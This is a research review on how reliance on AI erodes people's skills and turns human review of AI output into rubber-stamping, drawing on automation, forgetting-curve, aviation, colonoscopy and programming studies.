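# Skill decay and rubber-stamp oversight: dynamic models of growing reliance on AI

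## The loop from reliance to lost skill to weak review

People who hand part of their work to an AI system usually remain responsible for checking its output. Checking draws on the same skill as the work itself, and people keep that skill partly by doing the work. Heavy use of AI may therefore weaken their ability to check it, and people who check less well, or who have begun to doubt their own judgement, may hand over still more. Researchers have described parts of this loop in words since at least the 1980s. More recently, some have written it as equations, which can distinguish a decline that levels off from one that passes a point after which it is hard to reverse. The most severe outcome is *nominal oversight*, or rubber-stamping, in which a reviewer still looks at every output and signs it but catches almost none of the errors.

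In radiation oncology, a dosimetrist designs the plan that sets how much radiation reaches a patient's tumour and the healthy tissue around it. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 staff at a hospital system with five sites through their first year with an AI tool that drafts these plans for people to review and adjust. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two once she had seen the AI's version. It looked good enough to her, and it was good enough by the hospital's measures. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to build a plan from scratch, they took longer than they used to.

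The checking also changed. A senior oncologist said an inner alarm that used to go off when something was wrong in a complex plan now did so less often, and said, "My intuition is rusting." A physicist reported always checking the AI but sometimes feeling self-doubt even when disagreeing with it. That doubt feeds back into reliance, because people who distrust their own judgement have more reason to accept the next plan.

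The study illustrates the loop well but cannot establish that it occurs. No single person in the study goes through the whole loop, which is pieced together from several people's accounts. There was also no comparison group, and nobody counted how many poor plans got past review. Not everyone followed this pattern. One participant made at least one plan a week without the AI to stay in practice, and a senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan altogether for a patient with unusual anatomy.

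### Five premises

A little notation makes the general argument easier to follow. Skill, S, is how well a person does the task unaided, on a scale from 0 to 1. The delegated share, D, is the fraction of tasks that the person hands to the AI. AI capability, A, is how well the AI does the same task, on the same scale as S. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects. The argument then needs five premises:

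1. Delegating reduces practice.
2. Less practice lowers skill.
3. Lower skill lowers the catch rate, and so does a long run of outputs with few errors in them.
4. Lower skill and weaker checking raise the delegated share.
5. The combined feedback is strong enough to create a tipping point, a boundary beyond which a small further change sends skill and review to a different and lasting level.

Researchers can settle premises 1 to 4 for each task by measuring what people do and what happens to them. Premise 5 depends on a model because it concerns how the other four combine.

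Premise 1 is nearly self-evident, but it can fail if reviewers get practice by studying the output closely, or if an employer puts the hours saved into manual work. Staff in the radiation study proposed using the saved time for manual work, but an administrator doubted that a hospital that had just become 15% faster would agree.

Premise 2 holds better for some abilities than for others. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) consider the worry well grounded for specific skills but much less clear for basic cognitive abilities, which barely change even with deliberate training. S should therefore be read as skill at a particular task, and a fall in S does not mean that the person has become less intelligent. Early evidence also suggests that working with AI can weaken specific skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes studies in which reliance on AI degraded the abilities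 of physicians and software engineers, and endoscopists are among those who have done worse without the AI after working with it.

### Bainbridge's two claims

Premise 3 has the longest history. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers had automated whatever they could and left a human operator to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Bainbridge made two claims about that operator.

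Operators who only monitor a plant lose the skill to take over. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and makes the output oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially their timing, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a beginner. Takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge argued that knowledge depends on practice too, because people retrieve what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. The automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, and Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have them.

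The other claim is about attention, and it would hold even if skill never faded. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a machine has the job because it decides better than a person does, the person also lacks a clear basis for judging its decisions. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

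In this report's terms, the catch rate depends on both the reviewer's skill and *review effort*, the attention a person gives to an output before accepting it. Each needs its own remedy, because retraining does not relieve an operator's boredom and an alarm does not restore lost skill. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

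Bainbridge did not describe a loop. In the plants discussed in the 1983 paper, designers largely settled how much to automate, and a weaker operator did not cause them to automate more. In one anecdote, operators even chose less automation. Management had to be present during the night shift at one automated plant because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Premise 4 becomes more plausible when the person who checks the work also decides how much to hand over, as users of AI agents do. These systems carry out many steps of a task on their own and sometimes pause to ask for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users click through repeated requests and stop attending to what they approve. It sums up the longer-run effect as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper also considers the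 objection that people will adapt, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. It replies that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and needs the user's authorisation, so the user has to follow a plan of many steps as it unfolds. That is a fair reason to expect slower adaptation, but the paper's evidence that adaptation is failing consists largely of self-reports and early brain-recording work, so the objection remains open.

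Weaker checking can also raise reliance in a simpler way, because errors that nobody catches do not count against the AI. As a reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors, the AI will appear to improve, and giving it more work will seem reasonable. Still, premise 4 is the least secure of the four empirical premises. The night-shift operators and the oncologist with the unusual case both took work back, and people may do so because they enjoy the work or because the stakes frighten them.

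### Steady states, tipping points and hysteresis

Premise 5 needs some vocabulary from the mathematics of change, and commuting will do as an example. Suppose a person can either cycle or drive to work. Put their fitness on a scale from 0 to 100. Each ride adds 2 points, and every week takes away a tenth of whatever fitness they have:

change in fitness over a week = 2 × (rides that week) − 0.1 × (fitness)

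This is a *rate equation*, a rule that gives the speed of change from the present state. With three rides a week, a cyclist at fitness 40 gains 6 points and loses 4, so fitness rises. At 80 the same cyclist gains 6 and loses 8, so it falls. At 60 the gain and loss cancel and fitness stays the same, which makes 60 a *steady state*. It is also *stable*, because if illness or a holiday moves fitness slightly away from 60, it drifts back. Anyone who keeps to this routine ends up at 60, however fit they were at the start.

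Now suppose the route has a hill, so that how often the person rides depends on their fitness. At fitness 50 or above, the hill is pleasant enough and they ride four days a week. Below 50 it is miserable and they ride once. The same equation now has two stable steady states, one at 80 and one at 20. The person's starting fitness determines which one they approach, and the boundary at 50 is called the *tipping point*. Someone who starts at 52 gains 2.8 points in the next week and keeps climbing toward 80, while someone who starts at 48 loses 2.8 points and keeps falling toward 20.

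Suppose a cyclist with a fitness of 80 breaks a wrist and cannot ride at all. If the wrist heals after four weeks, fitness has dropped to about 52 and then climbs back to 80. If it heals after five weeks, fitness has dropped to about 47, and the cyclist now finds the hill miserable, mostly drives, and ends at 20. This is *hysteresis*, in which an effect persists after its cause is removed. To get back from 20, the cyclist would have to ride four days a week for seven weeks, hating the hill, before the old habit could sustain itself.

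Feedback alone does not guarantee any of this. Suppose riding rises gently with fitness, from two days a week at 0 to four days a week at 100. Unfit people still ride less, and riding less still makes them less fit, but there is only one steady state, near 67, and everybody drifts towards it. The hill produced two steady states because behaviour changed sharply over a narrow range of fitness. A person could accept premises 1 to 4 and still expect only one steady state.

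If skill takes the place of fitness and delegation the place of driving, the question is how sharply people's reliance responds to their skill. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) built a model in which practice raises S, delegation lets it decay, and D grows whenever the AI's work is better than the person's own. When they held D fixed, they found a single stable steady state, as with the cyclist on a set routine. When they let D respond to performance, they found two: full skill with no delegation, and full delegation with no skill left. Because both S and D change, the tipping point is a line through their possible combinations. A beginner can cross it with modest delegation, but an expert crosses it only with heavy delegation. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative and have not calibrated it to human behaviour. It also leaves out the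 catch rate, so the model alone does not establish a tipping point in review.

How permanent the damage looks also depends on the model. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents another pair of equations with two stable outcomes, in which people learn at a rate proportional to their remaining skill. Someone with no skill left therefore regains none when the AI is taken away. That result follows directly from the assumption about learning, and even under that assumption, any trace of skill grows back once delegation stops, though very slowly at first. The cyclist's hysteresis was milder because the body could recover at any time and only habit prevented it.

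### Skill that is lost, never acquired or unused

A reviewer who misses an error may have lost the skill to see it, may never have had that skill, or may have it but not be using it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) uses *deskilling* for the loss of a capability a clinician already had and *never-skilling* for the failure to develop one. *AI In Dental Education* describes deskilling as a risk for experienced clinicians and never-skilling as a risk for trainees whose AI does too much of the reasoning for them. Both works add *mis-skilling*, in which people learn the AI's mistakes as correct practice.

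Never-skilling can happen without any skill decay, and an organisation can miss it for years while its older staff remain competent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that juniors in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which are the tasks most likely to go to AI first. It suggests deliberately giving juniors some of that work, at the edge of what each can do. In a model, someone who never learned the skill starts with a low S, the riskiest starting point according to Huang and Vishnoi.

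When skill is unused rather than lost, the reviewer could find the error but does not look for it. Greengrass describes one form of this, metacognitive offloading, in which a clinician stops judging independently whether the AI's output is adequate for the case. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, likewise distinguishes automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice instead of searching for evidence oneself, from what it calls the deskilling cycle. It cites simulator studies in which professional pilots, who still knew how to fly, erred around 55% of the time even though they could have checked the information that would have exposed the fault. The article's example of the deskilling cycle is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them, and who may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

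The radiation study contains hints of all three conditions. Quick approvals suggest unused skill, slower manual planning suggests lost skill, and the researchers worried most about newer dosimetrists who had never fully learned to plan by hand. Skill that goes unused long enough can be lost, so the categories blur over time. Testing reviewers without the AI helps to separate them. A reviewer with unused skill performs as well as before, one who has lost skill performs worse than before, and one who never learned has no earlier results for comparison. Planting known errors in the AI's output, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, shows whether a reviewer is missing errors but not which of the three conditions is the cause.

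## How skill fades without practice and returns with it

The *decay rate* is how fast a person's skill declines without practice. In models of growing reliance on AI, this rate and the form of the equation that uses it come from older research. Engineers timed factory workers before and after production breaks, psychologists tested people on things they had once learned, and economists followed workers who left their jobs and came back. All of them found that unused skill declines, but they disagree about how fast it declines and whether the rate is constant.

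### Learning and forgetting curves

The usual formula for learning comes from Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who reported in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time total output doubled:

Tₙ = T₁ × n^(−b)

Tₙ is the time the nth unit takes, T₁ is the time the first took, and b is the learning exponent, a number between 0 and 1. With b = 0.322, each doubling of the number of units made cuts the time per unit by 20%, because 2^(−0.322) is 0.8. A beginner gets that 20% by making a second unit, while someone who has made 1,000 has to make another 1,000. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) point out that Wright found this pattern in the average cost of all units so far, and that Crawford later found it in the cost of each single unit, which is how most people now use the formula. Practice may not explain all of the improvement, since a factory that builds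 more planes may also buy better tools. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that people have nonetheless often read the curve as causal and set policy by it.

Research on forgetting began with Ebbinghaus's *Memory* (1885). He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited, and then relearned them. He measured *savings*, the percentage of the original learning time he no longer needed. According to SuperMemo's *Ebbinghaus and the forgetting curve*, savings were 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, got similar results from one person who spent 70 hours on the task, though their curve probably jumps upwards at about 24 hours.

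Ebbinghaus fitted a formula in the logarithm of time, savings = 100k / ((log t)^c + k), with k and c as constants. As Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *100 Years of Forgetting*, recount, researchers then spent a century looking for the right curve. Two candidates matter most for models of deskilling:

exponential: R = A × e^(−kt)

power law: R = A × t^(−m)

R is how much remains after time t, A sets the height of the curve, and k and m set how quickly it falls. In the exponential, a person loses the same fraction of what is left every month, whereas in the power law that fraction shrinks as time passes.

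Over a few weeks the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose we fit both to Ebbinghaus's savings at one day and at 31 days, which gives k = 0.016 per day and m = 0.14:

| Time since learning | Exponential | Power law | Ebbinghaus's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 35% | 62% | 58% |
| 1 day (fitted) | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 31 days (fitted) | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 15% | none |

After a year, the exponential leaves almost nothing, while the power law leaves 15%. The 20-minute result, which was not used in the fitting, favours the power law. An exponential that levels off above zero would do better than this one, but it would need an extra parameter.

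A power law can also arise from parts that each decay exponentially. Sikström (1999), in *Power function forgetting curves as an emergent property*, simulated a memory network in which individual connections decayed exponentially but differed in how fast they learned. The network as a whole forgot along a power curve. The fragile parts decay first, so what remains is mostly the durable parts, and the overall loss slows down.

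### A worked example: learning, a break and relearning

Jaber and Bonney's learn-forget curve model of 1996 joins Wright's curve to a power law of forgetting. Peltokorpi and Jaber (2022), in *Interference-adjusted power learning curve model with forgetting*, set out its equations. They need a few more symbols:

- N is the worker's experience when the break starts, counted in units: those made in this session plus any still remembered from earlier ones.
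- W is the working time that N units take, T₁ × N^(1−b) / (1−b).
- d is the length of the break.
- M is the length of break that would wipe out the skill completely.
- y is the number of units the worker would have reached by working through the break, [(1−b)(W+d) / T₁]^(1/(1−b)).
- f is the forgetting exponent, b(1−b) log N / log(1 + M/W).

The experience left after the break, u, is then N^(1+f/b) × y^(−f/b). Substituting for f and y turns this into something much easier to use:

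u = N^(1−r), where r = log(1 + d/W) / log(1 + M/W)

With no break, r is 0 and the worker keeps everything. With a break of length M, r is 1 and the worker keeps the equivalent of a single unit. The next unit takes T₁ × (u+1)^(−b).

For example, a clerk with b = 0.322 might take 60 minutes to write their first report of a certain kind. The hundredth takes 13.6 minutes, and by then the clerk has spent about 33.5 hours on the task. The clerk then does other work for 500 working hours, roughly three months. If we assume that 4,000 hours away from the task would erase the skill, r = 0.58 and u = 7. The clerk therefore returns with the experience of someone who has written seven reports, and the next one takes 31 minutes. Twenty reports later the time is down to 21 minutes, and getting back to 13.6 takes 93 reports in all. A clerk who had written 400 reports before the same break would keep the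 experience of about 20 and restart at 22 minutes, so more practice before a break gives some protection.

Real data look similar but rougher. Peltokorpi and Jaber reproduce the times of one person who assembled the same product 11 times, stopped for 70 days, and then assembled it eight more times. The first assembly took 22.5 minutes and the eleventh took 7.8. The first after the break took 14.3 minutes, so the person had lost a little under half of the improvement. The seventh after the break took 7.6 minutes.

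The model's main weakness is its total-forgetting time, M. Jaber and Sikström (2004), in *A Note on “An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Models”*, defended the model against an earlier comparison that had ranked it last of 14, and showed that it fitted six months of data from a car-radio factory about as well as the best rival. But in their best fit, M was about 500 million units of time, which in practice means that the skill is never completely forgotten. The longest break in the data lasted under 12 days, which is too short to show when a skill would be gone.

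### How much people lose

Arthur and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. They found almost no skill loss on the day of training, but a loss of well over one standard deviation after more than a year. Someone who starts in the middle of a group and loses one standard deviation falls to about the 16th percentile of the group's original scores.

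Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same period, but kept only skills that involve physical movement. The table compares the average loss in the 1998 analysis with Tatel's accuracy figures.

| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Movement skills, accuracy only (Tatel) |
|---|---|---|
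| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 0.13 (includes same-day tests) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Over a year | 1.27 | 2.51 |

Neither column forms a smooth curve. People cannot really be worse after two weeks than after two months, so the bumps must come from differences between the studies in each row. Some rows also have very little data, and the last has only three data points in the 1998 analysis and seven in Tatel's. Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, included only research relevant to workplaces and found a smaller average loss, 0.38, which had no clear straight-line relation to the length of non-use.

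Tatel then added newer research, for a total of 1,352 results from 457 sources, and treated time as continuous. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), compares these losses with the gains from training. People had lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months without using the skill, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months.

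These are averages over a very mixed collection. In Tatel's models, the length of non-use explained only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy and 5% for speed. Much of the rest presumably depends on the task and the test, and several patterns have emerged:

- **Cognitive and physical tasks.** Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. Wang's results point the same way. This matters for anyone who reviews AI output, since reviewing is mostly cognitive and Tatel's rates come only from skills with a physical component.
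- **Type of movement.** Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, distinguished continuous control, such as riding a bicycle, from procedures with separate steps, such as operating a computer, and suggested that people forget far more of the second kind. The meta-analyses disagree on this, and Tatel doubts that the distinction works for real jobs, which usually mix the two.
- **Complexity.** People retained complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because learning them takes more effort.
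- **Overlearning.** Training that continues after a person is already proficient helped retention in a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they analysed did not report enough to tell.
- **Occasional practice.** People who had a few chances to perform the task in the meantime kept more of their accuracy. Tatel found no such benefit for speed.

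Test conditions can hide a loss of skill. In 378 of Tatel's results, people did better after the gap than before it, and 122 of those gaps lasted more than a week. One likely reason is that people relearn during the test. If a study reports only the average of ten golf putts, nine decent putts hide a terrible first one. People may also trade speed against accuracy differently the second time, so a study that records only one misses a decline in the other. Tatel therefore suspects that published estimates of skill loss are too low.

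These experiments may, however, overstate how quickly experts lose skill. Most of them trained people and tested them later. Few followed experts with years of daily practice, who would lose skill more slowly under the learn-forget model.

### Relearning savings

*Relearning savings* are how much faster a person regains a lost skill than they first learned it. Tatel recounts early experiments that researchers ran on themselves. Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, did not type for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Another researcher went back to the typewriter after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. All the researchers had become worse, but they needed less time to recover the skill than they had needed to learn it.

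The assembly worker from the earlier example also saved time when relearning. Before the break, this person needed nine assemblies and about 97 minutes of work to get below 7.8 minutes per assembly. After the break, they needed seven assemblies and 68 minutes, which is 30% less time.

*Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* argues that savings in relearning time, unlike tests of present performance, track the underlying forgetting directly and don't depend on how long a person first studied, provided that memory strength grows in proportion to learning time. On recall tests, a stronger initial memory makes scores drop faster at first.

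Whether deskilling is reversible therefore depends on both how well a former expert performs now and how quickly they can relearn the skill. Someone may perform badly today and still be able to recover within weeks. This helps an organisation that notices the problem and has weeks to spare for retraining. It is little help in an emergency such as resuscitation, Tatel's example, where the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient lives. Savings from earlier learning also cannot help a junior who never learned the skill.

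Formal models often leave this out. In the learn-forget model, relearning follows the original curve, so the clerk who returned with seven reports' worth of experience improves exactly as a novice with seven reports would. *The enrichment paradox* is more pessimistic, because its learners improve more slowly the less skill they have left. The typing experiments suggest the opposite for former experts. But typing is a physical skill, and it is unclear whether the ability to spot a flaw in a contract or a treatment plan comes back as readily.

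### Depreciation of human capital

Economists treat skill as a kind of capital, which people build by investing time and which wears out. The standard model is in Ben-Porath's *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (1967). With S for skill, here without the upper limit of 1, the rate equation is:

change in S = c × (hS)^p × x^q − δS

A person puts a share h of their time and skill into learning and buys inputs x, such as tuition. The constants c, p and q describe how well this produces new skill, and δ is the depreciation rate. In this model δ applies whether or not the person uses the skill, so it also covers ageing and knowledge going out of date. A deskilling model needs a narrower term that covers only the loss from not practising.

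Career breaks offer a way to estimate how skill fades and returns. In *Interrupted Work Careers*, Mincer and Ofek (1982) followed American women who left paid work and later returned. Their wages were lower on return than when they had left, and the drop was larger after longer breaks. Wages then rose quickly, though the women did not fully catch up. Mincer and Ofek interpreted the rise as the repair of eroded skill, which is roughly comparable to relearning savings.

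Wages are an imperfect measure of skill, because an employer may distrust a gap in someone's career. Edin and Gustavsson (2008), in *Time Out of Work and Skill Depreciation*, used literacy tests that the same Swedish adults took twice, and found that a year out of work was associated with a fall of about five percentiles. Less able people may also spend more time out of work, which would make breaks look more harmful than they are. Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2022), in *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, avoided this problem by studying teachers in Greece, where the assignment system made waiting times close to random. An extra year without a post lowered the test scores of a teacher's later students by 0.05 standard deviations, and they estimated that teaching skill depreciates by 4.3% a year.

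Organisations can also lose what they have learned. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They modelled each month's stock of experience as a fraction λ of the previous month's stock, plus new output. They estimated λ at around 0.75, so a yard that stopped building would have only about 3% of its experience left a year later. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, studied the same programme with better data and found much slower forgetting. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that Lockheed lost about 40% of its experience each year while building the TriStar airliner. These figures are weak evidence about an individual's memory, because a company can lose experience when people leave, even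 if none of them has forgotten anything.

### One number for all of this

If we assume a constant proportional loss, we can put several of these estimates on the same scale:

| What declines | Estimated loss | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching skill, Greece | 4.3% a year | 96% |
| Production experience, Lockheed | about 40% a year | about 60% |
| Training gains in speed (*Procedural skill retention and decay*) | half in 13 months | 53% |
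| Training gains in accuracy (*Procedural skill retention and decay*) | half in 6.5 months | 28% |
| Production experience, Liberty ships (1990 estimate) | about 25% a month | 3% |

A modeller could defend almost any of these decay rates, depending on whether the model concerns an experienced professional, a recent trainee or a whole firm. The choice has large effects. If people permanently delegate half of their work, skill in Huang and Vishnoi's model settles at 0.5 when decay is as strong as learning and at 0.33 when it is twice as strong. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) uses the same rate for learning and forgetting, which puts skill at half of a worker's potential.

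A single decay rate also fixes the shape of the decline. If the proportional loss is constant, someone who has lost half of a skill in six months will have a quarter left after a year, whereas under a power law they may have much more. A single-rate model also describes a person only by their present skill, so it predicts the same future for a surgeon who has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 and a student who has just climbed to 0.3, although the surgeon would probably relearn much faster. To represent that difference, the model needs a second quantity for the skill a person can recover quickly, which falls more slowly than the skill they can show today.

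## Measured skill loss in aviation, medicine, programming and education

To show that skill has decayed, researchers need to know how well the same people performed before they relied on automation, and few studies have that information. Most experiments take people who are learning something new, let some of them use an AI, and test everyone afterwards without it. If the AI users score lower, they learned less, but we can't infer from this whether experts would lose skills they already have.

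### Hand-flying and navigation

Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, so they are a good group to study for skill decay. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

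Fine-grained measurements show that airline pilots with less recent practice fly less accurately by hand. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots hand-fly a landing approach in a simulator and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues had already found a similar link with recent flying in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (2010).

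These results are compatible, because a pilot's control may become less precise and still be good enough to land, while a gap in navigation or diagnosis can leave the same pilot not knowing what to do next. The pattern also fits general research on forgetting, which finds larger losses for cognitive tasks. But all three studies compared pilots with one another, and none had the same pilots' scores from years earlier. Decay is the most likely explanation, since airline pilots have to learn these skills to qualify, but the studies could not measure how much any pilot had lost.

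### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large intestine with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera passes them.

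*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

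The study's main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients who went without AI had been assigned to that group at random. The study also had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, which may have fallen as doctors got busier.

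The detection rate with the AI switched on strengthens this objection. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would be lower than before. But the data also fit Budzyń and colleagues' interpretation that AI had weakened the doctors' unaided work, and that earlier trials had exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors in this weakened state.

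The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall decline. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

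Even if the drop is real and the AI caused it, skill decay is an awkward explanation, because the doctors had hardly stopped practising. They did at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. It would be surprising if they lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months through lack of practice. Reduced effort fits better. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would mean they still have the skill but aren't using it. In a published letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may instead redirect their attention to other parts of the procedure, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own work hypothesis-generating.

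### Follow-up studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across.

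| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Of the six experienced doctors, three declined and three improved.

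This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial cannot rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Inexperienced doctors improve through ordinary work, which could hide a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in the Polish study may fade once doctors stop using AI.

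A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation and much longer. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas at the start kept improving, while the others stayed about the same. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and did not randomise patients. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

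A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a problem with AI-assisted work rather than evidence of lost skill. The result also shows that a steady adenoma detection rate can hide differences in what doctors find.

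*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the research on AI and doctors' diagnoses. It concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right for colonoscopy, where one study found a loss that may have several causes and two others found no loss.

### Losses after longer reliance

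Decay is more plausible when people have gone a long time without practice. Scientific American describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had used an automated system (not an AI) continuously for more than a decade. When their employer took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers a single group, but it is one of the clearer examples of decay because the accountants were already professionals and had gone so long without practice.

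The cancer specialists whom Ehsan and colleagues followed for a year fall somewhere between the accountants and the Polish doctors. Some became slower at planning by hand, so any loss would be decay of a skill they already had, but the study did not measure its rate.

### Learning to program with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

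The largest gap was in debugging, the ability to find and explain errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors and probably learned from having to fix them on their own. Reviewers who oversee AI-written code need the same ability.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the AI:

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
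| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

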